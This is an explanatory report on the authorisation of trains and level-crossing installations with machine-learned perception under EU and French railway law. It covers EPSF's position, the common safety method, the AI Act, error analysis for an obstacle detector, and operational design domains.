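# Authorising trains and trackside installations that contain machine-learned perception

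## What is authorised, and why a learned model is hard to prove safe

In the European Union, a new type of train or a new stretch of railway can enter service only after a public authority has authorised it. The applicant, usually a manufacturer or the company that manages the track, submits a file to show that the whole system is safe enough. Rail companies now want to put machine-learned perception into some of these systems. This software takes camera images or other sensor data and reports whether the track ahead is clear, or what a trackside signal displays. Its developers collect examples and use a training procedure that adjusts the software until its answers match them, instead of writing out rules for recognising a person or a green light. This makes the software useful where rules are hard to write, but it also takes away much of what railway engineers normally rely on to show that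 software is safe.

The French railway safety authority, the Établissement public de sécurité ferroviaire (EPSF), published its position on such software in *Artificial intelligence* (2023). The central rule is that equipment containing a learning algorithm gets no authorisation of its own. EPSF authorises the entire vehicle or fixed installation, and also considers whether that system fits safely into the railway around it. Under French railway law, for example, an obstacle detector on a train is authorised only as part of that train.

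EPSF calls the whole vehicle or installation the system. The system contains a perception subsystem, which delivers perception results to the part of the system that makes decisions. The perception subsystem contains the learned model, which is the trained function (EPSF calls it the inference model).

The rule exists because the harm a detector's errors can cause depends on how the detector is used. A detector that misses a fallen tree once in ten thousand encounters may be tolerable on a locomotive moving slowly around a depot but intolerable on a passenger train at full speed. *Machine learning algorithm in railway safety critical applications* (Boucault, Bahloul et al.), a conference paper that EPSF staff presented in 2022, concluded that nobody can assess the subsystem without considering the whole system.

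Under this rule, a supplier that sells one detector to several train builders cannot obtain a single approval that covers every sale; each builder has to make the argument again for its own train. EPSF eases this requirement a little by asking that the subsystem be "certifiable", meaning that evidence about it can enter the safety demonstration of the larger system. Builders can therefore reuse the evidence from one project to the next.

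The note of 23 October 2023 expands the 2022 paper. The French original, EPSF's *Intelligence artificielle* (2023), is a version 1 that EPSF describes as a first reflection. EPSF admits in it that it has no expertise in machine learning and wants to contribute to a debate between specialists. It does not appear to have published a second version, but it may follow up in another form. EPSF's *Contrat d'objectifs & de performance* (2026), its agreement with the French state for 2026 to 2030, promises a yearly note on the impact of new technologies and position notes on particular ones. Most of the 2023 text is therefore provisional. The rule against separate authorisation is more firmly established, because it follows from how European law defines the object of an authorisation.

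### Who decides, and on what evidence

That law is Directive (EU) 2016/797 on the interoperability of the rail system, which France transposed on 16 June 2019, according to EPSF's *Guide à l'usage des demandeurs d'autorisation par type* (2021). The directive sets different authorisation routes for vehicles and fixed installations.

The European Union Agency for Railways decides whether to authorise a vehicle that will run in more than one member state. If the vehicle will stay in one country, the applicant may choose between the Agency and the national safety authority. National staff do part of the work even when the Agency decides. A 2021 agreement sets the conditions on which the Agency delegates examination tasks to EPSF. Regulation (EU) 2018/545, which applies only to vehicles, sets out the practical arrangements from the first contact between applicant and authority to the final decision.

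Fixed installations (track, power supply, trackside signalling) are authorised by the national authority of the country where they are located. In France this is again EPSF, which authorises installations to enter service on both new lines and lines already in operation (EPSF, *Rapport d'activité 2025*, 2026). The Agency's only role here is to check, before an infrastructure manager invites tenders for trackside equipment of the European train control system, that the planned technical solutions are interoperable.

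Because of this split, two different bodies might judge separate safety demonstrations for the same trained network. The network could process images from a mast-mounted camera monitoring a level crossing, which is part of a fixed installation, and from a camera behind a train's windscreen, which is part of a vehicle.

France also has a lighter regime, created in 2022, for lines that carry only local passenger traffic. The first line to enter it runs between Xeuilley and Vittel in eastern France. The authorisation still applies to the vehicle. The Autorité de régulation des transports notes in its *Avis n° 2026-077* (2026) that vehicles on such lines need a type authorisation or a market authorisation from EPSF.

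Whichever route applies, the applicant carries the burden of proof. It defines the system, works out which requirements apply, analyses the risks and assembles the evidence. For vehicles, Regulation 2018/545 covers the case where neither the European technical specifications nor the national rules address an aspect of safety. The applicant must then find the requirements by following the risk management process in Regulation (EU) No 402/2013, known in the railway industry as the common safety method. Since the specifications contain no requirements for learned perception, the applicant must use this process for everything that is new about such a function.

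The second party is the assessment body, an independent organisation that examines how the applicant applied the common safety method and whether the results hold up, and then writes a report. It does not redo the risk analysis or take responsibility for it. (Other bodies check the system against the technical specifications and the national rules, which is a separate task.)

The authority acts last. It checks that the file is complete, relevant and consistent, then grants or refuses the authorisation without repeating the tests. EPSF writes that its purpose is to watch over a complex set of actors, and that it does not guarantee safety at every point and every moment in their place. It has 106 staff and, by its own account, no in-house knowledge of machine learning, so it could hardly do otherwise. In practice, the quality of a case for a learned model will depend on the applicant's engineers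 and on whether the assessment body has anyone who can find the flaws in their argument.

### Three ways to accept a risk

Under the common safety method, the applicant lists the system's hazards and shows that the risk from each is acceptable. It can do this in three ways.

An applicant can control a hazard by following a code of practice, a recognised standard or rule that the sector accepts as sufficient for that hazard. A train builder that designs its brakes to the established standards does not have to calculate from scratch how often brakes fail.

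It can compare the system with a reference system that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. The reference system must have similar functions and interfaces and be used under similar operating and environmental conditions.

Alternatively, it can estimate the risk explicitly by working out how often the hazard will occur, how severe the accident could be, and whether that combination is tolerable. The Regulation includes numerical design targets for technical systems, expressed in failures per hour.

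Applicants usually have to use explicit estimation for a new learned function because the other principles are hard to apply. As of 2023, EPSF knew of no requirement on machine learning in the interoperability specifications or in the French national rules. Engineers can use guidance from aviation or the car industry as a code of practice, but only if it is widely recognised in the railway sector or the assessment body accepts their justification for it. Comparison fails because neither a first-of-its-kind function nor anything like it has a service record. EPSF describes explicit estimation as the natural principle for disruptive innovations and says applicants use it more and more as new technologies arrive.

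The principle is chosen separately for each hazard, so the doors, brakes and fire protection of a driverless train can still rest on codes of practice. Only the hazards that involve the learned model need explicit estimation, chiefly a collision with an obstacle that the model missed and the passing of a signal that it misread. Once a train with learned perception has run safely for some years, its builder could offer it as the reference system for the next one, provided the conditions are alike.

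All three principles rest on a minimum requirement that French railway engineers call GAME, for *globalement au moins équivalent*, or "globally at least equivalent". A new or modified system must not lower the overall level of safety. In an explicit demonstration, this means that the frequency of each hazardous situation must stay below a threshold that depends on how bad the resulting accident could be.

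Participants at a regulatory meeting that EPSF held for the sector in December 2025 still debated the application of the method in the 2013 Regulation, more than ten years after the Regulation came into force. The European Commission is now preparing a mandate to revise all five common safety methods, and EPSF expects the analysis of risk when something changes to be one focus of the revision. The rules may therefore change before an applicant finishes a long project started today.

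### Automatic metros and trains on open lines

Driverless trains are not new, but the older ones do not serve as the reference system. Explaining why requires the grades of automation (GoA), the scale that the industry uses for automation.

| Grade | Who drives | Who watches the track |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | The driver, on sight | The driver |
| GoA1 | The driver, with equipment that brakes the train if it exceeds its limits | The driver |
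| GoA2 | Equipment accelerates and brakes; a driver stays in the cab | The driver |
| GoA3 | Equipment; staff on board but no driver | Equipment, or nobody if the track keeps obstacles out |
| GoA4 | Equipment; no staff needed on board | Equipment, or nobody if the track keeps obstacles out |

Up to GoA2, a driver watches the track ahead. Learned perception can help the driver but does not replace them. From GoA3 upwards, either a technical system must watch the track or the railway must be arranged so that this is unnecessary.

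Metros took the second course. Boucault and colleagues date fully automatic metros to the 1980s, with the Port Island Line in Kobe and the VAL in Lille. The trains receive their instructions as data over a dedicated communication system between train and track, so they have no signals to read. This requires the operator to equip the infrastructure as well as the vehicles. Tunnels, viaducts, fences and platform doors largely keep people and objects off the rails, so the engineers of these lines never had to prove that a machine can recognise a person on the track.

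Companies intend autonomous trains for ordinary lines to run on existing tracks without modification. A French police research note, the Gendarmerie nationale's *Trains autonomes, enjeux et perspectives*, explains that the intelligence therefore has to be on board, because conventional trains will keep using the same tracks and a second signalling system for the autonomous ones would be expensive and disruptive to build. The surroundings are also harsher than a metro's and closer to a self-driving car's, except that a train needs a very long distance to stop and cannot swerve.

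Where the European Train Control System sends movement instructions to the cab by radio, a driverless train does not need to read trackside signals, but the equipment is spreading slowly. EPSF counts about 8,000 kilometres of line in Europe with the European Rail Traffic Management System, which includes the train control system, against a goal of 100,000 by 2050. France has a little over 1,000 kilometres on a network of nearly 28,000, and plans for about 6,100 by 2044 if funding is available. For some decades, then, a driverless train will have to read signals made for human eyes if it is to travel widely in France. Radio signalling also does not detect obstacles such as fallen trees.

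So the metros' good record cannot justify accepting a learned function under the second acceptance principle, because the operating conditions differ on exactly the point in dispute.

### What training changes

A conventional safety function might require a train to brake when it exceeds the permitted speed by more than a set margin. An engineer writes that rule, a programmer turns it into a comparison between two numbers, and a reviewer can check by reading the code that it matches the rule. According to EPSF, if the rules are complete and the software encodes and executes them correctly, the result will be the expected one. The demonstration of safety can therefore rest on the rules and the code.

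A learned model also contains rules and code, but what it does depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters. The code defines a family of possible functions, and the parameters determine which of them the model computes. The learning algorithm, not a designer, sets the parameters during training.

EPSF discusses only supervised learning, in which every training example is labelled with the right answer. In unsupervised learning the algorithm looks for groupings in unlabelled data, and in reinforcement learning it tries out actions and learns from a reward. Neither is the usual choice for reading signals. EPSF also leaves aside models that take the safety decision themselves, which it thinks need deeper study, and concentrates on models that perceive and pass their result on.

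Written out, supervised learning is a search. Let $f_\theta$ be the model with parameters $\theta$, let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the training images and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ their labels, and let $\ell$ be a measure of how far an answer is from the label. Training looks for

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The quantity that matters on the railway is a different one:

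$$P\big(f_{\hat\theta}(X) \text{ is wrong or too late}\big),$$

where $X$ stands for whatever the sensors will deliver in service, at the places and in the weather where the train will run. The "too late" belongs there because EPSF counts an output as accurate only if it is both what was expected and in time to be of use. A perfect review of the code can establish that the computer evaluates $f_{\hat\theta}$ as intended. It gives no information about the second expression.

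EPSF breaks the error down using the example of a model that has to tell a "path clear" signal from every other signal. If all possible images were points on a plane, a boundary would surround those that truly show a clear path, but nobody knows exactly where it runs. The kind of model the designers chose may be unable to follow this boundary everywhere, however well they train it. The training data may not represent all the situations that occur in reality, leaving parts of the boundary without examples. Training may also stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best possible; deep neural networks, the layered models behind most image recognition, come with no guarantee that training will find the best solution. These gaps closely resemble what statisticians call approximation, estimation and optimisation error, but the usual statistical theory assumes that the training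 data come from the same source as the data in service, which on a railway must itself be proved.

None of these is a programming mistake. A team could write flawless code and still have all of them.

Boucault and colleagues raise the subtler problem of how a designer can demonstrate that the output rests on the correct characteristics of the input. If most red signals in the training images hang from one type of gantry, the model may learn to recognise the gantry as well as the lamp, or instead of it. It will then score well on test images from the same lines, and nobody could tell from that score alone that it would fail where the infrastructure manager has put up a different gantry.

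### Traceability, coverage and verification

Railway software standards were developed for the first kind of software. For years the main one was EN 50128, which the European standards body CENELEC replaced in 2023 with EN 50716. The standards grade software by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4 for safety functions, and the developer's duties grow with the level. Three of these duties are difficult to meet with a learned model.

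Traceability means that the developer can follow each requirement through the design to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it, and can follow each piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it. This is easy with the speed rule. With "detect a person on the track", no particular piece of code fulfils the requirement. The behaviour comes from all the parameters together, often many millions of them, and no single one means anything by itself. Changing a handful of them to correct one error may cause another elsewhere. The developer can still trace which requirement led to which images in the training data, who labelled them, and which training run produced which parameters. This record is useful, and EPSF wants the choice of architecture and the conduct of the training documented, but it links the requirement to the development process rather than to the model's behaviour.

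Coverage measures how thoroughly a program has been tested. The developer runs the tests and records which statements and branches they exercised, since untested branches may contain faults. A neural network has hardly any branches. Its program is a long series of multiplications and additions that runs in nearly the same way for every image, so a single photograph can exercise almost all of it. Full coverage therefore does not show how the network will perform in conditions such as fog. Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as the share of artificial neurons that the tests activate, but a high share has no established link to a low rate of misses. A meaningful measure would be how many of the possible situations outside the train the tests cover, but nobody has a complete list of those situations.

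Verification checks, at each stage of development, that the stage's output agrees with its input. This requires a specification exact enough to compare against. No such specification exists for perception, because nobody can define "person" in terms of pixels, and if somebody could, learning would be unnecessary. Labelled examples take the place of the specification, but they are finite, contain some mistakes, and do not define what the model should do with any other image.

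Mathematical proof helps only in part. For a given image $x$, formal tools can sometimes prove that no disturbance smaller than $\varepsilon$ in any pixel changes the answer:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{whenever } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

This rules out one kind of fragility around images the developer already has. It does not show that the original answer was right, and it does not extend to scenes unlike any in the collection. Boucault and colleagues judged in 2022 that a formal demonstration of accuracy was hard to envisage given the state of the art, and they assumed that the safety demonstration would be partly statistical.

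That assumption is a bigger break with railway practice than it may sound. The standards give failure rates to hardware but not to software. Conventional code does not wear out; it either contains a design fault or does not, so the developer follows a demanding process to leave as few faults as possible. For a perception subsystem with a learned model, EPSF asks for a maximum probability, within the scope of use, for each erroneous output that could lead to a hazardous situation. The process still counts, because a badly run training is reason enough to distrust the result, but the applicant must also produce a number and defend it.

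### The AI Act and railway law

One might expect the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, to supply the missing requirements. For railways it does so only indirectly.

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6(1), these include safety components of products that are covered by the EU product laws in Annex I and need a third-party conformity assessment. The Act's requirements apply directly to products under Section A of Annex I. Section B lists the transport laws, including Directive 2016/797, and Article 2(2) exempts products under these laws from nearly all of the Act.

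An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), changed the text. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the amended Article 2(2), as set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provisions that apply to high-risk systems under Section B are the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which amend other laws and contain final provisions. The articles on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where developers can try out a system, apply only to the extent that the sectoral law has taken up the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

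The European Union also made the definition of a safety component more precise. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and a recital excludes systems that serve only purposes such as user assistance, convenience or automation. A signal reader should not avoid this definition by being labelled automation, because the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers health and safety, and misreading a signal plainly does.

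A learned model that watches the track can therefore be high-risk under the Act while its developer has almost no obligations under it. The substantive requirements are to come through Article 106, which adds a paragraph to the railway Directive. Under that paragraph, the Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems when it adopts technical specifications that concern AI safety components. Those requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, cover risk management, data quality, documentation, automatic records, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. "Take into account" leaves the Commission some freedom, which it will need because requirements such as human oversight have an unusual meaning on a GoA4 train with nobody aboard.

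Railway law still determines everything else: who authorises, what is authorised, how much risk is acceptable, and who checks the demonstration. A train builder does not go through a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. It is less clear that Section B applies to vehicles on lines that a country has taken out of the Directive's scope, such as the French local passenger lines.

The new Article 60a may be the most useful part for projects in the near term. It lets member states permit real-world tests of Section B systems to check them against Articles 8 to 15, if the state first sets up a framework for them and notifies the Commission of it. The tests must also comply with the railway's own rules on testing.

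The rules for high-risk systems under Article 6(1) and Annex I now apply from 2 August 2028, two years later than the Act's general date of application. In the same Omnibus, the legislators moved machinery from Section A to Section B and obliged the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by that day. For the other Section B sectors, including railways, the recital sets no date, only "in due course". The Agency for Railways is working on the next round of technical specifications and aims to make a first recommendation at the end of 2026; EPSF's examples of its contents are a 5G-based radio system and the digital coupler for freight wagons. Until a specification covers learned perception, an applicant has to rely on the common safety method and whatever evidence its assessment body can be persuaded to accept.

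## Describing the system and treating the model as a black box

An applicant has to describe the train or installation it wants to put into service before it can estimate any risk. EPSF expects an overview of how the whole system works, where the perception subsystem sits in it, and what that subsystem contributes to each function. The description must also explain how staff will operate and maintain the system, with particular attention to organisation and human factors.

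For a driverless train, much of this work is finding out what the driver used to do. Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, designed a train controller on paper to see which parts of it could pass certification. Four modules do what the driver did by sight, which is to detect obstacles, classify signals, locate the train from landmarks, and watch passengers getting on and off. Each module passes its result to a central program, the kernel, and only the kernel commands the brakes.

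Drivers also notice things that a forward-facing camera does not capture. Haxthausen and colleagues mention the sound of a rail breaking, and the excessive movement of the dampers when a high-speed train takes a switch at 170 km/h instead of 100. The description therefore has to name what will detect such problems instead, such as maintenance trains that examine the rails with ultrasound. The same researchers think a remote control link is necessary so that a person can take over a train in difficulty. If the applicant provides one, the description should also cover the people who operate it.

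### What "black box" means here

In the system description, EPSF lets the applicant treat the perception subsystem as a black box. The applicant states the subsystem's input and output data, and how the rest of the system, or a person, uses each output. The applicant can describe how the subsystem works internally in another part of the file.

"Black box" has two other meanings in this field. In *safe.trAIn*, a presentation of a German research project on driverless regional trains, Zeller (2025) calls AI a black box because its behaviour is hard to interpret. EPSF also uses the term for a robust recorder that stores the model's input data for accident investigators. In the system description, the term only indicates how much detail the applicant gives at that point, and an engineer could describe a radar or a relay in the same way.

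The applicant has to decide where the box begins. Software often crops a camera image or corrects its brightness before the learned model processes it. If this step lies outside the box, the applicant must describe it with the rest of the system. If it lies inside, the box's input is the raw image, so a fair test of the box has to start from raw images.

The outputs need the same care, because "obstacle" may be too little information for the train to act on. In the design by Haxthausen and colleagues, the module delivers "obstacle present in distance d", since the kernel needs the distance to choose between the service brake and the emergency brake. The module must also distinguish an obstacle on the train's own track from a train approaching on the adjacent track. If it reports a person at 600 metres who is actually at 300, or places them on the wrong track, the train may fail to stop even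 though the module detected the person.

### Working through the obstacle example

EPSF uses a simplified obstacle detector to show what an applicant can learn without examining the model's internals. A camera films the track ahead, and the perception subsystem reports one of six things: nothing, a human, an animal, a tree, a rock or smoke. If it reports nothing, the train keeps its current traction setting. For a human, an animal, a tree or a rock, the train starts emergency braking. For smoke, it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, because the smoke may come from a trackside fire that could spread to a stationary train nearby.

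Once the reactions are fixed, the applicant can work out the consequence of every possible report for every possible object:

| Really ahead | Reported: nothing (traction unchanged) | Reported: human (emergency braking) | Reported: animal (emergency braking) | Reported: tree (emergency braking) | Reported: rock (emergency braking) | Reported: smoke (accelerates to permitted maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
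| Nothing | Correct | Needless stop | Needless stop | Needless stop | Needless stop | Needless acceleration |
| Human | Collision | Correct | Brakes as it should | Brakes as it should | Brakes as it should | Collision at higher speed |
| Animal | Collision | Brakes as it should | Correct | Brakes as it should | Brakes as it should | Collision at higher speed |
| Tree | Collision | Brakes as it should | Brakes as it should | Correct | Brakes as it should | Collision at higher speed |
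| Rock | Collision | Brakes as it should | Brakes as it should | Brakes as it should | Correct | Collision at higher speed |
| Smoke | Passes the fire without speeding up | Stops beside the fire | Stops beside the fire | Stops beside the fire | Stops beside the fire | Correct |

Twelve of the thirty possible errors do not change how the train responds. If the subsystem reports a human as a tree, the train brakes as it would for a human. If it reports nothing, the train continues towards the person, and if it reports smoke, the train also speeds up.

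In the bottom row, a train that mistakes a fire for a tree and brakes may stop next to the fire. Braking is the safe reaction everywhere else in the table, but here it is dangerous. Reporting the fire as nothing is less serious, because a train already moving under power will keep going. The errors in the top row mainly cause delays, although hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor, and a builder would have to count that harm if it happened often.

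Boucault and colleagues conclude that the safety demonstration needs the accuracy of two distinctions: whether there is an obstacle at all, and whether that obstacle is smoke. Let $O$ be the true object and $R$ the report. The two error probabilities to limit are then

$$p_{\text{collision}} = P\big(R \in \{\text{nothing, smoke}\} \mid O \in \{\text{human, animal, tree, rock}\}\big)$$

and

$$p_{\text{fire}} = P\big(R \in \{\text{human, animal, tree, rock}\} \mid O = \text{smoke}\big).$$

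Reports that arrive too late for the train to react count as errors in both.

An ordinary image-recognition score can rank a less safe obstacle detector above a safer one. Suppose that detector A identifies the obstacle correctly in 90% of encounters and mistakes it for another kind of obstacle in the rest, while detector B identifies it correctly in 99% and misses it in the rest. B scores higher, but a train using A brakes in every encounter, while a train using B fails to brake in one out of a hundred.

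The applicant can merge the four obstacles on the reported side of the table, but should keep them separate on the true side. Hitting a rock endangers the passengers and hitting a person endangers that person, so Zeller lists two safety objectives for the perception system. A single average over all obstacles could hide the fact that a detector finds every rock but misses one child in twenty.

The twelve harmless errors are harmless only on this train. Another builder might decide that its trains should not brake for animals. The same model, with the same parameters, would then cause a collision whenever it classified a human as an animal.

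The example also allows only one report at a time. A firefighter standing in smoke belongs to two categories that require opposite reactions, so a real design would need a rule for such cases.

### A detector at a level crossing

The same method works for a fixed installation. *６月２４日、小田急線で「AI 踏切画像解析システム」を導入* (2026), an announcement by the private Tokyo railway Odakyu, describes an AI detector introduced at four level crossings on 24 June 2026. It uses video from existing safety cameras. The software picks out pedestrians (including wheelchair users), bicycles and motorbikes, and tracks their movements. If it detects one still inside the crossing after the barriers have come down, the signalling equipment sends approaching trains a signal that applies their brakes, and also lights a warning lamp for the crew. Both measures end automatically once the crossing is clear.

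As on the train, confusing a cyclist with a pedestrian should change nothing, because the reaction is the same. If the system misses a trapped person, that person depends on the crossing's other protection, which may be very little. Most conventional crossing detectors are designed to find cars. Seibu Railway's *3D 画像解析踏切監視システム導入実証*, a report on another Japanese camera trial, counts 65 foot crossings on the company's network that have no detector. At those crossings, a train driver gets a warning only if somebody presses the emergency button.

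The automatic release allows an error that does not arise in the train example. The software may detect a person, lose track of them because they have fallen and lie still, and report the crossing as clear. The signalling would then withdraw its warning while the person is still there. An applicant would therefore need separate accuracy figures for "someone is trapped" and "the crossing is clear again", and would also have to show that the first report arrives while the train still has room to stop.

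Odakyu calls the system AI but doesn't explain how its developers built it. Global Railway Review's *Improving rail crossing safety with artificial intelligence* describes an earlier Odakyu trial at a different crossing as based on machine learning. The 2026 system very probably contains a learned model too, since few engineers today would write rules by hand to tell a wheelchair from a bicycle, but an assessor would have to confirm this.

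The question matters because a detector can do much the same job without any learning. In *Obstacle Detector for Level Crossing using Infrared Camera and Image Processing*, Nakasone, Mukojima and Nagamine describe one from Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute. The institute worked with neural networks until 2018, then changed its method, partly because it had problems producing training data. The newer detector uses a heat-sensing camera. It computes a background from the previous 20 frames, subtracts it from the current frame, and checks whether what remains has the size and shape of a person. For each frame, it outputs 1 if it detects a person and 0 if it doesn't.

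A conventional control unit uses this stream of digits to decide whether to stop the trains. After every 1, it holds the state at 1 for the next $N$ frames, so that a short run of misses does not interrupt the alarm. If the state stays at 1 for more than $M$ frames, the unit stops the trains. With $N=7$, $M=10$ and ten frames per second, raising an alarm takes about a second.

The researchers also calculated how well the unit filters false detections. With these settings, a false detection dies out only if the next nine frames contain no other, or just one at the very beginning or the very end. If each frame has an independent probability $p$ of a false detection, the chance that the first one leads to a false alarm is

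$$1-\big[(1-p)^9+2p(1-p)^8\big],$$

which is 6.8% for $p = 1\%$. The chance that a false detection occurs at a given frame and leads to an alarm is therefore only 0.068%.

The assumption of independence did not hold in a field test in the snow in Hokkaido. Passing vehicles left warm tyre tracks, which produced false detections for up to 15 seconds at a time, far too long for the control unit to filter out. The detector missed nobody in that test or in a second test in the rain in Tokyo. The recordings contained almost 9,000 frames showing people, but at ten frames per second a single pedestrian accounts for dozens of frames, so there were far fewer separate encounters.

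From the outside, this detector and Odakyu's are so similar that an applicant could write much the same system description for either. But an engineer has to look for their weaknesses in different ways. Nakasone and colleagues could tell from how their method worked that a person who stood still would gradually become part of the background, so they added a step that remembers such a person until they move again. An engineer can't spot a weakness like this by reading a neural network's parameters.

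### Opening the box on four points

For this reason, EPSF asks the applicant to describe the system and then to justify the accuracy of the outputs by describing the model's architecture, training and validation, and the hardware it runs on.

The applicant describes the architecture to show that this kind of model suits the function. A network that processes each frame separately, for instance, may suit reading a steady signal but not a flashing one. The description also gives investigators a record of what was on board if something later goes wrong.

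When describing the training, the applicant must explain what the developers did to get the best result and why the training data represent the intended scope of use. EPSF leaves open whether the applicant must also prove that training reached the optimum. Such proof seems unnecessary, because a model can meet its safety target without being the best possible one.

For validation, the applicant explains how the design process contributes, how the test data were produced and relate to the training data, and which metric it used and why. The obstacle table for EPSF's imaginary train helps with the choice of metric, because it shows that a metric penalising the confusion of humans with trees measures something that has no bearing on safety.

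The hardware matters because a trained model may not behave identically on every computer. Developers often train a network on large machines and then round its parameters so that it runs fast enough on a small one, and the rounded network is strictly a different function. EPSF therefore requires the hardware in service to be the same as in the validation tests, though it may differ from the hardware used for training. The applicant must also show that the computer performs the expected calculations in time and keeps calculation errors under control. EPSF has not settled whether this requires a secure arrangement, such as three computers of which two must agree.

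Even together, these four descriptions do not fully explain how the system gets from input to output, and Zeller considers such an explanation unfeasible. The safe.trAIn project instead requires engineers to be able to observe each component's inputs and outputs, to a degree matching its influence on safety, and to apply explanation techniques to individual components where useful.

One such test examined whether a network had learned the concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail" for its class "obstacle". It had learned both, but their scores were identical. Zeller infers that the class responds to a context the two concepts share, much as a network that reads signals may learn the gantry along with the lamp. Zeller also notes that there are no clear guidelines for interpreting these scores, so a result like this gives engineers a reason to investigate further but does not measure the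 risk.

### Informing a program, deciding alone, or advising a person

In the obstacle example, the learned model passes its output to a conventional program, which makes the decision. EPSF distinguishes this from a model that advises a human operator and from a model that makes the safety decision on its own, a case it leaves aside.

It can be hard to tell whether a learned model informs a decision or makes it. Kintetsu, a railway based in Osaka, has run a camera system at a crossing near Kyoto since May 2026. According to Jiji Press' *TOKYO REPORT* (2026), the software draws a blue outline around each pedestrian and turns the outline reddish purple when it detects imminent danger. The system then automatically activates the crossing's emergency button. If a learned model outputs "danger", it has in effect made the decision. If the model outputs only positions, and a written rule raises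 the alarm when somebody remains between closed barriers for more than a few seconds, the learning is confined to perception. The system description has to make clear which of these the applicant has built.

The same kind of perception can also move from informing train crews to applying the brakes. Odakyu's developers had earlier supplied a crossing monitor to Nagoya Railroad, which put it into regular operation in November 2023. Nagoya Railroad's *AI 画像解析装置を導入した踏切監視システムの運用を開始し、踏切道の保安度向上を図ります* (2023) describes a link to a display device near the crossing. By May 2025 the system was in use at more than 50 crossings, and Nagoya Railroad's *AI 画像解析を活用した踏切監視システムが導入５０カ所を突破* (2025) describes its purpose as passing information quickly to train crews. This role is closer to advice, since a person still has to act on the information. At Odakyu's crossings the output also applies the brakes, so the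 safety case would have to rely on it much more heavily.

EPSF asks for somewhat less when a model advises a person than when it acts without human intervention. The applicant should specify an expected accuracy rather than a guaranteed one. The operator must be able to understand the output, perhaps with the help of a stated confidence level, and must have other means of checking it. Operator training should cover the model's limits, and the applicant should provide reminders that the model can be wrong.

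These measures work for false alarms, which a person can examine and dismiss, but they do not help with misses, which produce no warning to check. EPSF gives the example of a system that looks for cracks in rails and proposes repairs. *Deep Learning for Railway Safety and Maintenance* (De Donato, 2023) studies a similar case at level crossings, where one network analyses the sound of the warning bell and another locates the barriers on video so that maintenance staff can learn of faults. If the first network classifies a failing bell as working, its output gives maintenance staff no reason to inspect it.

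How much a miss matters depends on whether the person using the system has another source of information. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority is looking for a company to test a camera on the front of a subway train that would alert the operator to people or objects on the track, as Khalifeh (2026) reported in *MTA wants AI cameras on subway trains to spot people*. The operator will presumably keep watching the track and may see a person the camera system misses. A miss then leaves the train no less safe than it is today, provided the camera does not make the operator watch less carefully. An applicant cannot assume this, which is one reason the description has to cover how people will actually work with the system.

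### Why learning should stop at perception

The strongest reason to leave the decision to conventional software is that it makes an analysis like the obstacle table possible. The applicant could fill in every cell because the subsystem had six possible outputs and the train had a fixed reaction to each. If one learned model turned camera images directly into brake commands, there would be no intermediate report to compare with the true object. The applicant would have to show that the command was right in every situation the train might meet.

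The separation also limits how much of the train needs new methods of proof. Haxthausen and colleagues describe the kernel's behaviour completely with state machines, models that list every state a program can be in and every condition for moving to another. Engineers can check such a program against the existing railway standards before the train enters service. The kernel also has fixed responses to perception failures. It makes an emergency stop if obstacle detection fails, and slows the train if the train's position becomes uncertain. In their 2022 conference paper, the researchers also cite the finding that the standards of the time forbade AI-based software above SIL 1, while automatic train protection requires SIL 4.

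Haxthausen and colleagues apply the same caution to decision software that is not learned. After an emergency stop, a person or a program has to work out how to get the train moving again. A program that reasoned from general rules could deal with unforeseen events, but the rules for train control are very extensive and differ considerably between European countries. Checking that the program contained the right rules would take tremendous effort, and proving that it always reached a decision in time would be very hard. They therefore prefer a small library of fully specified recovery procedures, and accept that a person will have to take over more often.

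Confining the model to perception also loses information. A driver who sees children playing close to the line may slow down before any of them steps onto it, but if the subsystem can report only obstacles on the track, the kernel receives no input that would make it slow the train. Designers can add outputs to recover some of this information, but each one enlarges the table and requires another accuracy figure.

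The separation also does not make the perception any better, because the kernel acts on whatever report it receives. The kernel can catch some errors by comparing reports with the train's position and a map of the line, for example when the subsystem reads a signal where there is none. It cannot catch a missed person this way, because the map does not show who is on the track.

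## Setting the scope of use and the degraded modes

A detector that finds 99 people out of 100 on a clear afternoon may find hardly any in fog. EPSF therefore wants the system description to state the limits of use: the maximum speed, the limiting light (night, strong sunlight) and weather (snow, fog), and any constraints exported to the operator or the maintainer. The applicant sets these limits for normal operation and again for the degraded modes, which are more restricted ways of running when a sensor fails or conditions worsen. Every accuracy figure in the file applies only within these limits.

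Engineers of automated vehicles call such a set of limits an operational design domain. The German standards body DIN provides a taxonomy of operating conditions for fully automated rail vehicles in its *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail*. It gives the applicant headings to fill in, but no values. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) points out that a road vehicle's domain is specific to that vehicle and changes whenever its sensors change. A builder that replaces a camera cannot assume that the old limits still hold.

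For a driverless regional train, the scope might look like this (all values are invented):

| | Normal operation | Degraded mode | Outside the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 80 km/h | 40 km/h | No automatic running |
| Distance at which the subsystem reliably detects a person | At least 400 m | At least 115 m | Less than 115 m |
| Light | Day and night, except low sun in line with the track | Low sun in line with the track | None |
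| Weather | Dry or light rain | Moderate fog or snow | Dense fog, heavy snowfall |
| Sensors | Camera and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) | Lidar only | Lidar failed |
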